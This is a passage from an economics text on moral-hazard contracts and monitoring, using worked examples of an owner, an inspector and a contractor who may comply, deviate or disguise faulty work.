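R is 2.2 at the first cut-off and 16.9 at the last. It grows without limit as the cut-off falls, so the owner can make the expected penalty as small as she likes. She only has to raise the wage enough to offset that penalty, and her cost therefore approaches what she would pay if she could watch the contractor.

### What the severe penalties depend on

The scheme requires that there be no upper limit on the size of penalties. The contractor whose satisfaction is 10√w starts with a little over 50 units of satisfaction and cannot go below zero, even if the owner takes everything he has, so a penalty of 74 is impossible. The lowest cut-off he can face is about −0.7, where his expected penalty is 2.3.

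Some common models allow unlimited penalties. If satisfaction is the logarithm of income, it falls without limit as income approaches zero. The model then has no best schedule, because a rarer and harsher penalty improves on any given one. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, avoid this in their example of a manager with logarithmic satisfaction and normally distributed output by requiring that pay never be negative. For all but the lowest outside options, the best contract then pays nothing up to some level of output, and pay rises in a straight line above it. Holmström had likewise kept pay within bounds set by the two parties' wealth. Moroni and Swinkels, in *Existence and non-existence in the moral hazard problem*, show that with logarithmic satisfaction a best contract can fail to exist for some costs of effort even when extreme signals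 play no central part.

The owner also needs to know the probability of very low scores, and she will rarely have the data to estimate it. Only one compliant job in 741 scores below −2, so she would need about 7,400 such jobs to see ten. Even a small mistake about the spread of scores can make the scheme fail. If the inspector is more precise than she thought, and the standard deviation is 0.8 instead of 1, a deviator scores below −2 only 0.6% of the time. The penalty of 467 then adds only 2.9 to the expected cost of deviating, and the contractor deviates. With the cut-off at 0.5 and the penalty of 26, the same mistake would do no harm, because a more precise inspector makes deviation less attractive.

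Azevedo and Wolff point out that extreme outcomes are not very informative about effort when output follows a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal. With three degrees of freedom and the same two means, a low score is never more than about 3.1 times as likely if the contractor deviates as if they comply. The ratio peaks at a score near −1.3 and falls back towards 1 for lower scores, because a compliant contractor is almost as likely to get a terrible score as one who deviates.

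Accidents cause a similar problem even if scores are otherwise normally distributed. Suppose that 1% of jobs score below every cut-off whatever the contractor does, perhaps because a storm damages the work before the inspector arrives. The next table shows a compliant contractor's expected penalty when the owner knows the true distribution and sets the smallest penalty that deters deviation.

| Cut-off | Normal scores | Normal scores with 1% accidents | Thick-tailed scores |
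|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| −2 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |

In both of the less favourable cases, moving the cut-off from −1 to −2 makes the contractor worse off. With accidents, a cut-off of −3 would raise his expected penalty to 77, because almost every compliant contractor who scored below it would have had an accident. By the informativeness principle, an owner who can identify accidents should ignore the scores they produce. The severe scheme therefore works only if she can identify nearly all accidents.

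Finally, she must be willing to impose the penalty. If the scheme works, every contractor complies, so the owner knows that anyone who scores below the cut-off is innocent. Stole notes that once the agent has acted, both sides can gain by replacing the risky contract with a safer one. An agent who expects this has no reason to comply, so the principal must commit in advance not to renegotiate. Committing is harder with a penalty of 467 than with one of 26. A later section discusses penalties that the principal is reluctant to carry out.

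### When checking small deviations is not enough

With two actions, the principal has only one deviation to rule out. Holmström's original model allows any level of effort, which creates a separate incentive constraint for every alternative. He replaced these constraints with the requirement that a slight change in effort should not benefit the agent. This is called the first-order approach, and Holmström acknowledged that he had to leave its validity open.

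The approach is misleading when the agent's best alternative is to give up. In Azevedo and Wolff's example, the toughest contract pays the manager nothing for output below $113,100 and is designed to produce an average output of $177,200. He is worse off if he works slightly less than intended, but just as well off if he makes almost no effort. A principal who checked only small deviations would miss this second constraint and could offer a contract under which the manager does better by giving up.

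In this example, the first-order approach becomes valid with a slightly better outside option, once the manager must receive the equivalent of at least $600. A more generous contract raises the manager's payoff from working by more than the payoff from giving up. Azevedo and Wolff prove a similar result for any sufficiently high outside option, under conditions that include the monotone likelihood ratio property. Student-t output violates this property, and the approach can then fail even when the outside option is good. Very poor results carry little information about effort in that case, so the principal doesn't penalise them, and the agent has less to lose by making little effort.

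The original informativeness principle rests on the same shortcut. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* points out that it uses only likelihood ratios between neighbouring levels of effort. A signal that reveals total idleness but cannot separate slightly different levels of effort would fail that test, even though it could be valuable to a principal whose agent is tempted to do nothing.

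## When a few grades do as well as a fine score

With the risk-averse contractor, the inspector's full score saved the owner less than 1% compared with a pass-or-fail grade. If the contractor is risk-neutral, the full score may save her nothing, even if the gap is capped or he can't pay fines.

### Why one cut-off can be enough

Suppose the contractor is risk-neutral and his only alternative to complying is to deviate. The owner sees the full score and can pay a different amount for each value, but her highest and lowest payments can't differ by more than G. Let t(s) be the amount she pays for score s above her lowest payment, so that t(s) lies between 0 and G. Complying then raises the contractor's expected pay by

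Σ t(s) [f(s | comply) − f(s | deviate)]

The lowest payment drops out because he gets it either way. Each score adds its own term to the sum, so the owner can choose each t(s) separately. If a score is more likely under compliance, the bracket is positive and she should set t(s) to its maximum, G. If it is more likely under deviation, she should set t(s) to 0. The strongest incentive therefore uses only two payments and switches between them where the likelihood ratio equals one.

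The incentive is G times the sum of the positive brackets, which is called the total variation distance between the two distributions. This sum is also the largest J that any pass-or-fail rule can achieve with these scores.

For the inspector's scores, the brackets are positive for 3 and 4 and sum to 0.22 + 0.48 = 0.70, so the inspector's existing cut-off is the best one for an owner with a capped gap. If she paid in equal steps, with nothing for a 1, a third of the full bonus for a 2 and two-thirds for a 3, complying would add only 0.577 of the full bonus to the contractor's expected pay. She would then need a full bonus of 17.34 instead of 14.29, partly because she would be rewarding a score of 2, which is twice as likely when the contractor deviates as when he complies.

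Two payments are also enough if there is no cap but the contractor can't pay fines. The cheapest schedule then pays only for the score with the highest likelihood ratio. The owner pays 20.83 for a 4 and nothing otherwise, at an average cost of 10.42. A third payment helps when both limits apply. With a cap of 16, her best schedule pays 16 for a 4 and 10.55 for a 3. Its average cost is 11.16, compared with 11.43 for the best single bonus.

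### The cost of a misplaced cut-off

In the previous section's example, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 under compliance and 0 under deviation. The likelihood ratio equals one at a score of 0.5.

| Cut-off | J | Smallest gap | Average pay if the gap is a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.136 | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| 0 | 0.341 | 29.3 | 24.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 26.1 | 18.1 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 29.3 | 14.6 |
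| 2 | 0.136 | 73.6 | 11.7 |

Moving the cut-off half a unit from its best value in either direction widens the gap by only 12%, but a cut-off of 2 needs a gap 2.8 times as large as the best cut-off does. An owner who can offer a bonus of at most 30 could use any cut-off between 0 and 1, but she could not make a cut-off of 2 work.

The last column shows that the cut-off with the smallest gap isn't the cheapest if the contractor can't pay fines. Average pay keeps falling as the cut-off rises, because a higher cut-off lowers the false pass rate, which reduces the contractor's rent.

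The best cut-off on the inspector's four-point score differs for each of three kinds of owner. The last column of the next table uses the risk-averse contractor from the previous section, who can take a pay cut after a fail.

| Lowest passing score | Smallest gap, risk-neutral | Average pay, risk-neutral, no fines | Average pay, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.83 | 10.42 | 26.09 |
| 3 | 14.29 | 11.43 | 25.33 |
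| 2 | 18.18 | 17.27 | 25.16 |

An owner with a tight cap should pass a score of 3, and one who can't collect fines should require a 4. With the risk-averse contractor, the owner should fail only a score of 1. A compliant contractor then fails 5% of the time, so he bears little risk, and her average payment is only 0.01 higher than with the full score. Much of the apparent cost of a coarse signal in that example came from a badly placed cut-off.

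### Paying for more grades

Finer grades may still be worthwhile if they cost little. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* studies a principal who sorts raw performance data, such as recordings of call-centre conversations, into a limited number of grades. Her monitoring cost depends only on how likely each grade is, and it rises whenever she splits a grade in two.

A piece of data matters only for how strongly it indicates compliance, measured by z = 1 − f(s | deviate) / f(s | comply), the bracket in Holmström's condition. In the best system, each grade covers one unbroken range of z, and higher ranges earn more. If a well-paid grade included some weaker evidence than a badly paid one, the principal could swap equally likely pieces of data between the two, which would strengthen incentives without changing her monitoring cost. She also never keeps two grades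 with the same average z, since both would earn the same wage and merging them saves money.

In the paper's worked example, the agent's satisfaction is √w, wages can't be negative, and z is equally likely to take any value between −½ and ½ if he complies. Complying lowers his satisfaction by one unit. With two grades, the best cut-off is z = 1/6 and the average wage is 27. The average wage falls to 25 with three grades, 24.5 with four, and 24 with unlimited grades. A principal who pays 1 for each extra grade should therefore stop at three.

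Finer grading helps even less with the inspector's scores. With the risk-averse contractor, adding a third grade to the best two saves the owner 0.01 per job, and adding a fourth saves 0.0002.

The model takes the raw data as given, so it covers the cost of processing recordings but not the decision to install better microphones. For firms with several employees, it predicts that rising processing costs will lead them to evaluate employees as a group rather than individually.

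### Costs of writing the contract

A principal may also need to prove in court what the agent did. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, distinguish two kinds of costs of doing so. She bears front-end costs before the agent acts, for example when she pays lawyers to define each obligation, and back-end costs afterwards, when she gathers evidence of what he did.

In one model, the agent has private information about himself and chooses from a menu that pairs each promised action with a payment. If the principal can prove that he did something else, he pays a large fine. She decides in advance which actions she will be able to tell apart, and each pair she distinguishes adds to her costs.

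Front-end costs, however small, always make the best contract coarse. Suppose a contract treats all actions within an interval of length t alike. Adding a distinction in the middle of the interval brings a gain at most proportional to t³, because the actions already available are close to the ones the principal wants. The cost is proportional to t², because she has to separate every action in the upper half from every action in the lower half. When t halves, the largest possible gain falls to an eighth but the cost falls only to a quarter. Once the interval is short enough, another distinction costs more than it gains, so the best contract has finitely many levels.

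Back-end costs do not have this effect, even when they are large. The principal pays them only for actions that agents take, so an extra distinction adds to her costs only to the extent that agents use it. Back-end costs change which actions she asks for, but she still does best with a continuous range of actions.

Corrao and colleagues also find that the number of levels has an upper limit, which doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. They suggest this could explain why billion-dollar contracts contain phrases as vague as "best efforts". Unlike the contractor's case, their basic model has no monitoring errors, but they report that the main results still hold when evidence and court decisions are noisy.

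### Watching until the evidence is clear

In the models so far, the principal collects her data first and then decides how to grade it. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) let her decide as the evidence comes in whether to keep watching. The agent is risk-averse, chooses his effort once, and has limited liability. His effort sets the average rate at which a noisy record rises, and the principal pays a constant amount per unit of time to observe it.

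The principal's best policy is to track how far the record is above or below what the intended effort would produce on average. She stops monitoring when this score reaches an upper or lower limit. The agent gets a base wage if the score reaches the lower limit, and that wage plus a fixed bonus if it reaches the upper limit. There are no intermediate wages because she never stops at an intermediate score.

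The proof replaces the choice of when to stop with a choice of the final score's distribution. If the agent makes the intended effort, the score drifts neither up nor down, so its average at stopping is zero. Suppose the principal stops watching when the score reaches +1 or −2. The score reaches +1 first with probability 2/3, and the average watching time is 2, which equals the variance of the final score. By the same equality, the principal can choose any distribution with a mean of zero at a cost equal to its variance. Georgiadis and Szentes then show that the cheapest distribution has only two possible values.

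The result holds only if the agent is sufficiently risk-averse. An agent with logarithmic satisfaction is risk-averse enough, and the contractor, whose satisfaction is 10√w, is exactly on the boundary. If the agent is less risk-averse than the contractor, the principal can get as close as she likes to the cost of perfect observation by offering a huge bonus with a tiny probability. This is Mirrlees's scheme with rewards in place of penalties.

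The single-bonus result also requires that the principal be free to stop monitoring at any time. If she has to decide in advance how long to monitor, her final reading can take any value, and each value earns a different wage. Georgiadis and Szentes therefore explain single bonuses where supervisors can keep checking until they are satisfied, but not where a firm collects the same annual data on everyone.

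### Choosing the signal on someone else's behalf

A regulator or professional body may decide what the principal gets to see, and the principal then chooses the contract that is best for her. *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* shows that if the regulator can produce an outcome with some signal, it can also do so with a two-valued signal, whether the agent is risk-neutral or risk-averse.

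Suppose the contractor is risk-neutral and has limited liability. A compliant job is worth 30 to the owner, and a deviating one is worth nothing. To give the contractor s on average, the planner designs a test that a compliant job always passes and a deviating job passes with probability 1 − 10/s. J is then 10/s, so the smallest bonus that induces compliance is s, and a compliant contractor always collects it. A perfect test gives him 10, just enough to cover his cost. If half of deviating jobs pass, he gets 20, and if two-thirds pass, he gets 30 and the owner keeps nothing.

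The planner can therefore transfer the whole surplus to the contractor by making the test worse at catching deviation. This works only because payments can't fall below zero. If the owner could charge the contractor, the contractor would earn nothing above his cost under any test.

### Many readings and a lenient cut-off

Principals often have many readings of the same behaviour, such as reviews from every student in a class. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) studies how quickly the principal's cost approaches its level under perfect observation as the number of readings, n, grows. The agent is risk-averse, chooses one of finitely many actions before any readings come in, and can't be paid less than some minimum.

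They find that two wage levels are enough to make the excess cost shrink at the fastest possible rate, roughly exp(−Kn), where n is the number of readings. K measures how easily the hardest deviation to detect can be told apart from compliance. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of f(s | deviate) / f(s | comply) over the readings that a deviator produces. For the two normal distributions above, K is ½, so each extra reading cuts the excess by about 39%. If pay instead rises linearly with the average reading, the excess shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

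The two wage levels achieve this rate only with a very lenient cut-off, just above the average reading a deviator would produce. With many readings, nearly all the excess cost comes from compensating a compliant agent for the risk of falling below the cut-off anyway. A lenient cut-off makes this extremely rare. It also lets some deviators pass, but the principal can offset this with a slightly larger gap between the two wages. Pay that varies with every reading, by contrast, constantly exposes the compliant agent to small risks.

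Frick and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose satisfaction from pay w is 1 − exp(−0.1w) and whose cost of complying is 0.8. Under perfect observation the principal would pay 16.09. The table shows how much more she pays on average under three schedules, worked out from their formulas and assumptions:

| Readings | Two wages, cut-off 0.1 | Two wages, cut-off 0.5 | Straight-line pay |
|---|---|---|---|
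| 5 | 1.20 | 8.62 | 2.59 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

With ten readings, the lenient cut-off removes almost all of the excess, while the cut-off halfway between the two averages does worse than straight-line pay. How well two wages work therefore depends on the cut-off, and a principal who can't place it well may prefer a sloping schedule. Frick and colleagues cite a survey of firms with bonus contracts, which found that the most common practice was to give the bonus to at least three-quarters of the workers.

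The result limits the number of payment levels, not the detail in each report. For the contractor, K is 1.53 per inspection if the inspector reports his full score and 1.15 if he reports only pass or fail. An owner who combines many independent inspections therefore needs about four pass-or-fail reports to match three full scores. She should keep the detail in the reports and simplify only the final payment.

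The advantage of two wages disappears when the agent can adjust his effort smoothly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators whom a company pays to say which of two language model answers they prefer. An annotator can judge any fraction of the items carefully and answer the rest at random. The company checks n items, for instance by testing whether the annotator's answers are consistent.

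With effort on this continuous scale and n items checked, the shortfall from perfect observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n under straight-line pay, and no other contract improves on that rate. With two payments, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Checking four times as many items therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter under straight-line pay, but only to a little under half with two payments.

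The two papers reach opposite conclusions because they consider different deviations. With finitely many actions, every deviation differs from the intended behaviour by a fixed amount, so a large sample will reveal it. But an annotator can also deviate slightly, by taking care over 89% of the items instead of 90%. A lenient cut-off gives him almost no reason to avoid this, since he would pass either way. Liu and colleagues therefore give a reason to use pay that rises gradually with the score where workers can reduce their effort by small amounts, even if two wages would be best for deterring outright neglect.

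### Effort and timing around a threshold

Agents can also respond to a threshold by changing when they make an effort. Suppose the contractor does ten jobs a month, learns each result at once, and gets a single bonus if at least seven pass. Once seven have passed, he has nothing more to gain from the safety procedure, and once four have failed, he has lost the bonus. If he follows the procedure on the first nine jobs, the tenth can affect his pay only if exactly six have passed, which happens 18% of the time. In the other 82% of months, he does better by skipping the procedure on the last job.

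If the owner pays 14.29 for each pass, every job carries the same incentive whatever happened on earlier jobs. Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1987) developed this argument in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. In their model, the agent adjusts his effort continually as he watches his progress, and the principal pays him at the end. They showed that the best contract is linear in the total result.

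The argument for pay that rises in a straight line with measured results depends on two assumptions, that the agent's attitude to a given risk doesn't depend on how much he has already earned and that his cost of effort is equivalent to a sum of money. Past luck then gives the principal no reason to change the incentive, so the best incentive today is also the best one tomorrow. Under a threshold, past luck changes the agent's incentive even though the work hasn't changed. The result can fail if the agent becomes more willing to take risks as he gets richer, so the argument doesn't establish that straight lines are best in general.

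The main models of Georgiadis and Szentes and of Frick and colleagues avoid this problem by having the agent choose his effort once, before any results come in. Frick and colleagues extend their result to an agent who can change his effort, but far less often than readings arrive. Their case for two wages is therefore strongest when the agent can't follow his score, as when a contractor gets his results only at the end of the month and so doesn't know to stop complying after his seventh pass.

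In *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, Paul Oyer (1998) looked for signs of this behaviour among manufacturers. Salespeople and executives often earn bonuses for reaching a target within the company's financial year. Since companies end their financial years in different months, Oyer could separate the effect of the deadline from seasonal demand. Sales tended to be higher at the end of the financial year and lower at the start of the next one.

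We would expect this if salespeople hurried customers into buying before the deadline. But they may also have worked harder as it approached, which would have been partly what the company wanted. Oyer couldn't fully separate the two using sales figures for whole companies, and he didn't have each employee's contract. His evidence supports the claim that deadlines change when sales happen, but we can't tell from it how much a straight-line contract would have saved.

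### Cameras and teachers' attendance

A pay scheme can grade each day's work coarsely even if total pay rises steadily. Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested such a scheme in a randomised experiment in rural Rajasthan, India, reported in *Incentives Work* (2012). The experiment covered 113 small, single-teacher schools run by the charity Seva Mandir. In 57 of them, the teacher had a pupil photograph the class at the start and end of each day with a camera that stamped the date and time.

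A day counted only if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and showed enough children. Each day was therefore a pass or a fail, and a teacher who stayed for six hours earned no more than one who stayed for five. Teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to ten valid days and 50 more for each additional valid day, so 20 days earned 1,000 rupees, the fixed monthly salary in the comparison schools.

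The researchers measured attendance through unannounced visits, not the photographs. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the comparison schools. Children's test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Teachers who came to school were about as likely to be teaching in both groups, so there was no sign that teachers in the camera schools offset their better attendance by doing less in class.

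The comparison between schools can't show whether the cameras or the payments made the difference, because the same teachers got both. The floor of 500 rupees helps to separate the two effects. Near the end of a month, a teacher who had missed too many days to get past ten earned nothing extra by turning up, although the camera still recorded his attendance. Attendance among such teachers jumped when a new month began and each day counted towards pay again. Teachers who had already passed ten days, and so earned 50 rupees for every further day, showed no similar jump. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan also estimated a model of teachers' daily decisions and concluded that most of the improvement came from the payments.

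## When the agent has several ways to pass

A teacher in the Rajasthan experiment could have gone home between the two photographs and still earned credit for the day. The contractor may have a similar option. Suppose he can skip the safety procedure and then disguise the job to look as if he had followed it. The disguise costs him 4 and gets past the inspector with probability 0.7. If the owner pays a bonus for a pass and nothing for a fail, his three actions are worth the following to him:

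| Bonus | Comply | Disguise | Deviate openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 14.29 | 1.43 | 6 | 1.43 |
| 60 | 38 | 38 | 6 |

The bonus of 14.29 was enough when open deviation was his only alternative, but now it leads him to disguise the job. Compliance costs 6 more than the disguise and raises his chance of passing by only 0.1, so the gap must be at least 6 / 0.1 = 60. In general, if the intended action costs c and passes with probability p, every cheaper action k that passes less often sets its own minimum:

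x − y ≥ (c − c_k) / (p − p_k)

To get compliance, the owner must meet the largest of these minimums. If the contractor can pay fines, she can do this at an average cost of 10, with a base wage of 22 and a fine of 60. If he can't, compliance costs her 48 on average. If the job is worth only 30 to her, she would then do better to offer no bonus, because any bonus between 6.67 and 60 only pays for disguises.

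The required gap rises to 120 if the disguise passes 75% of the time and to 600 if it passes 79% of the time. At 80%, no gap works, because the disguise then earns the same pay as compliance and costs the contractor 6 less. The owner can't solve this by paying more after a fail, as she could with an inverted monitor, because the contractor would then do best by deviating openly.

### Which actions a principal can induce

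Suppose the contractor can use either the earlier disguise, which passes 70% of the time, or a more elaborate one that costs 12 and passes 85% of the time. The owner needs a gap of at least 60 to make compliance as good for the contractor as the simple disguise, but a gap of at most 40 to keep him from paying 2 more for the elaborate one. No gap meets both conditions, so she can't deter both disguises at once, although she could deter either one if it were the only one available.

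A contractor who used the elaborate disguise two-thirds of the time and the simple one otherwise would pass 80% of the time at an average cost of 9.33. A compliant contractor also passes 80% of the time, but at a cost of 10. Under every schedule, the mixture therefore beats compliance by 0.67, so at least one of the two disguises must also beat compliance.

Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, credits the general rule to Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*. A principal can induce an action unless some mixture of the other actions produces every signal with the same probability at a lower average cost. In symbols, the action is out of reach if there are weights λ_k ≥ 0 on the other actions such that

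Σ λ_k q(s | k) = q(s | intended) for every signal s, and Σ λ_k c(k) < c(intended)

The two disguises illustrate the easier half of the proof. The harder half is that some schedule always works when no such mixture exists, which follows from a theorem on linear inequalities that Ky Fan published in 1956. The proof assumes that rewards and penalties can be as large as necessary, so an action can meet the condition and still need a gap of 600 that nobody could pay. The result also implies that a principal can always induce an action that makes some signal more likely than any other action does, because she can attach a large enough reward to that signal.

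When the monitor reports only pass or fail, we can picture the condition by plotting each action as a point, with its pass probability on the horizontal axis and its cost on the vertical axis. A string pulled tight underneath the points traces their lower convex envelope. With a gap of G, the agent's payoff is G times his pass probability minus his cost, so he picks the first point that a line of slope G touches as it rises from below. The line never touches a point above the string first, so the principal can induce only the actions on the string.

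With only the simple disguise available, the string runs from open deviation to the disguise with a slope of 6.67, then to compliance with a slope of 60. The contractor changes his action at gaps equal to these slopes. With the elaborate disguise added, the string runs straight from one disguise to the other and passes below compliance, at a height of 9.33.

On the graph, an alternative leaves the required gap unchanged if it lies on or above the straight line from open deviation to compliance. The line's height is 8.57 at a pass probability of 0.7, so a disguise that passes 70% of the time raises the gap only if it costs less than 8.57.

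Suppose the owner sees the contractor disguise the job but can't prove it in court. According to Sekiguchi, Hermalin and Katz found that she can avoid paying him extra for bearing risk. After he acts, she offers a new contract that replaces the uncertain payment with a sure one he values equally. That sure payment depends on what the original schedule was worth to him after his action, so she still can't induce an action that the original schedule could not. If he makes the new offer instead, she can induce such actions.

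### What more signal values add

An owner who sees the full score may be able to distinguish actions that look the same in a pass-or-fail report. Suppose compliant and disguised jobs both pass 80% of the time, but compliant jobs score a 4 with probability 0.5, while disguised jobs score a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.2. The cheapest schedule without a cap on payments was a bonus of 20.83 for a 4. Under that schedule, the contractor's expected pay is 6.25 higher if he complies than if he disguises the job. This covers the extra cost of 6, so the schedule still gives him a reason to comply.

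Merging scores can make an action impossible to induce, but random errors in recording them often don't. Suppose the clerk reverses one verdict in ten, and the owner wants to pay 60 after a true pass and nothing after a true fail. She can give the contractor those payments in expectation by paying 67.50 when the clerk reports a pass and charging 7.50 when he reports a fail. Xia shows that one signal can induce everything another can, whatever the agent's costs, if and only if payments based on the first can recreate every pattern of expected payments that the second allows. This test is easier to meet than Blackwell's, because the payments can be of any size or sign. The clerk's errors make the payments larger without changing which actions the owner can induce.

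Repeated pass-or-fail inspections can't separate two actions if each inspection is equally likely to pass either action and the errors are independent. They can help if a disguised job passes each inspection only 70% of the time, compared with 80% for a compliant job. The compliant job then passes two independent inspections with probability 0.64 and the disguised job with probability 0.49, so a bonus for passing both inspections needs to be only 40, instead of the 60 needed with one inspection. A bonus for passing at least one of the two would have to be 120. This more lenient rule needed the smaller bonus when open deviation was the only alternative to compliance, so adding the disguise reverses the ranking.

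The ranking changes again if a disguise that fools one inspector also fools the other. Disguised jobs then pass both inspections 70% of the time, more often than compliant ones, so the strict rule can't induce compliance at all. The lenient rule can induce it with a bonus of 23.08. An owner therefore needs to know how inspectors err on disguised jobs, and she can't learn that from their record on openly deviating ones.

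### Tasks that the monitor misses

Many agents can also choose how to divide their effort between work that the monitor picks up and work that it doesn't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. The paper also mentions a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students the answers to improve her performance rating.

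In their model, a school can measure effort on basic skills, perhaps with some noise, but cannot measure effort on higher-order thinking. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of one more unit of each. Let D be the amount of effort on thinking skills that the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If she is risk-neutral and does some of both, the best rate of pay for basic skills is

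B₁ − D × B₂

For example, if B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and D is one half, the school should pay 4 per unit instead of 10. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, D is negative and the school should pay more than 10. The formula can also give a negative rate, but if the school paid for lower scores, teachers who could lower them without effort would do so. The best rate may then be zero even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

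Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why a homeowner might not offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time. She can measure the completion date but not his attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing to her without that attention. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and detail, so he follows her wishes. Even a small linear bonus for speed would lead him to put all his effort into speed, so the fixed wage is the best linear contract even if he is risk-neutral.

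This argument relies on the builder doing useful work without a bonus. The contractor in the running example won't, since he deviates whenever his pay is fixed. Removing his bonus saves the cost of disguises but doesn't make him comply.

A principal can also protect unmeasured work by limiting what else the agent may do, or by putting the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. Giving the agent ownership can help too. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentives. Their explanation is that franchisees own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason not to neglect it for short-term sales. The comparison fits the model but doesn't rule out other explanations, such as franchisees being more willing to take risks.

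### Measures that reward the wrong effort

A measure can also reward effort that is worth nothing to the principal. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that contracts based on something other than the principal's objective generally fail to give ideal incentives, even to a risk-neutral agent. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) described each performance measure by two numbers, its misalignment with the objective and its risk.

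Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in treating distortion as an angle. Let the list f give the value to the principal of a unit of effort on each task, and let g give the number of points each unit adds to the measure. The cost of effort on a task is half its square. For an agent with risk aversion r and a measure with variance σ², the best pay per point is

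|f| |g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. If the measure rewards tasks in proportion to their value, the angle is zero and cos θ is 1. A more distorted measure has a larger angle and calls for lower pay per point.

Suppose a risk-neutral contractor can put any amount of effort into careful work and into concealing faults. Each unit of careful work is worth 10 to the owner and concealment is worth nothing, but a unit of either adds one point to the inspector's score.

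| What the score counts | Pay per point | Careful work | Concealment | Value of the work | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Careful work only | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

At 10 per point, concealment costs as much as the careful work gains. The owner's best option with this score is to halve the pay to 5 per point, but this also halves the careful work and leaves her with half the surplus that an undistorted score would allow. With a risk-neutral agent, the share of that surplus she gets is always cos²θ. Averaging many scores would reduce their variance but would not change θ.

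Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for weaker incentives, as does Baker, because stronger ones also pull effort towards the wrong activities. Weaker incentives also reduce the useful work that the measure does pick up, by an amount that depends on the agent's options. When effort is adjustable, a small cut in pay loses a little careful work, but when the contractor has to choose between compliance and a disguise, cutting the gap from 60 to 59 loses compliance altogether.

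Fixed pay doesn't always remove the distortion either. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that a teacher with no bonus may still teach to the test because good scores could lead to a higher salary later.

### When the principal doesn't know every action

An owner who doesn't know about the disguise can't account for it. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by the worst that could happen if the agent has others. Both parties are risk-neutral, and the agent's pay can't fall below zero. Unlike the owner, who relies on an inspector, this principal sees the value of what the agent produces and can base pay on it.

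Suppose the principal knows of an action that costs the agent 10 and produces 40, and she offers him half of whatever he produces. He can earn 20 − 10 = 10 from that action, so he will choose another only if it gives him at least 10 after its cost. His pay must then be at least 10, and because she keeps as much as she pays him, she also gets at least 10, even if she doesn't know what the other action is.

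A bonus for reaching a target may protect the principal much less. If she pays 20 for any output of 25 or more, the known action still gives the agent 10. But he might also have a costless action that produces 25 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. He would prefer that action because it earns him slightly more than 10 on average, and she would be left with about 2.50 on average.

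Carroll proves that no contract offers a better guarantee than the best fixed share. For a single known action, that share is the square root of the ratio of its cost to its expected output, which is one half in this example. The result depends on the floor on pay, because without it the principal could sell the whole project to the agent for a fixed price and secure the full surplus from the known actions.

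Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, qualifies the result by showing that the principal can often improve her guarantee by choosing at random between several fixed shares. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, derive straight-line pay from a different assumption. Their agent can add risk to his output without changing its average, and does so wherever the pay schedule rewards gambling. If he is risk-neutral and has limited liability, straight-line pay is the principal's most profitable way to prevent this.

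### Changing the monitor

None of this protects an owner who sees only a pass or a fail. If s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, every possible schedule pays y + (x − y)s, which is already linear in s. Carroll's guarantee works because the principal gains whenever the agent's pay rises, but here a disguise that always passed would earn the contractor the full bonus and give the owner nothing, whatever x and y were. The owner therefore has to improve the monitor. A later section covers the same problem in language models that learn to produce answers a verifier wrongly passes.

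The owner could have the inspector visit unannounced during the work, when disguises are harder to keep up. If this lowers the disguises' pass rate from 70% to 60%, the required gap falls from 60 to 30, and at 50% it falls to 20. Once disguises pass no more than 38% of the time, the gap is back to 14.29 and open deviation again determines it. Raising the cost of disguises also lowers the gap, but that cost would have to more than double, from 4 to 8.57, to bring the gap down to 14.29.

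The two-valued tests in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* would also remove the contractor's reason to use the disguise. They pass every action cheaper than the intended one at the same rate, so the disguise would cost 4 without raising the chance of passing. With such tests, a principal can get any action whose value minus its cost is not negative and is at least as high as the cheapest action's.

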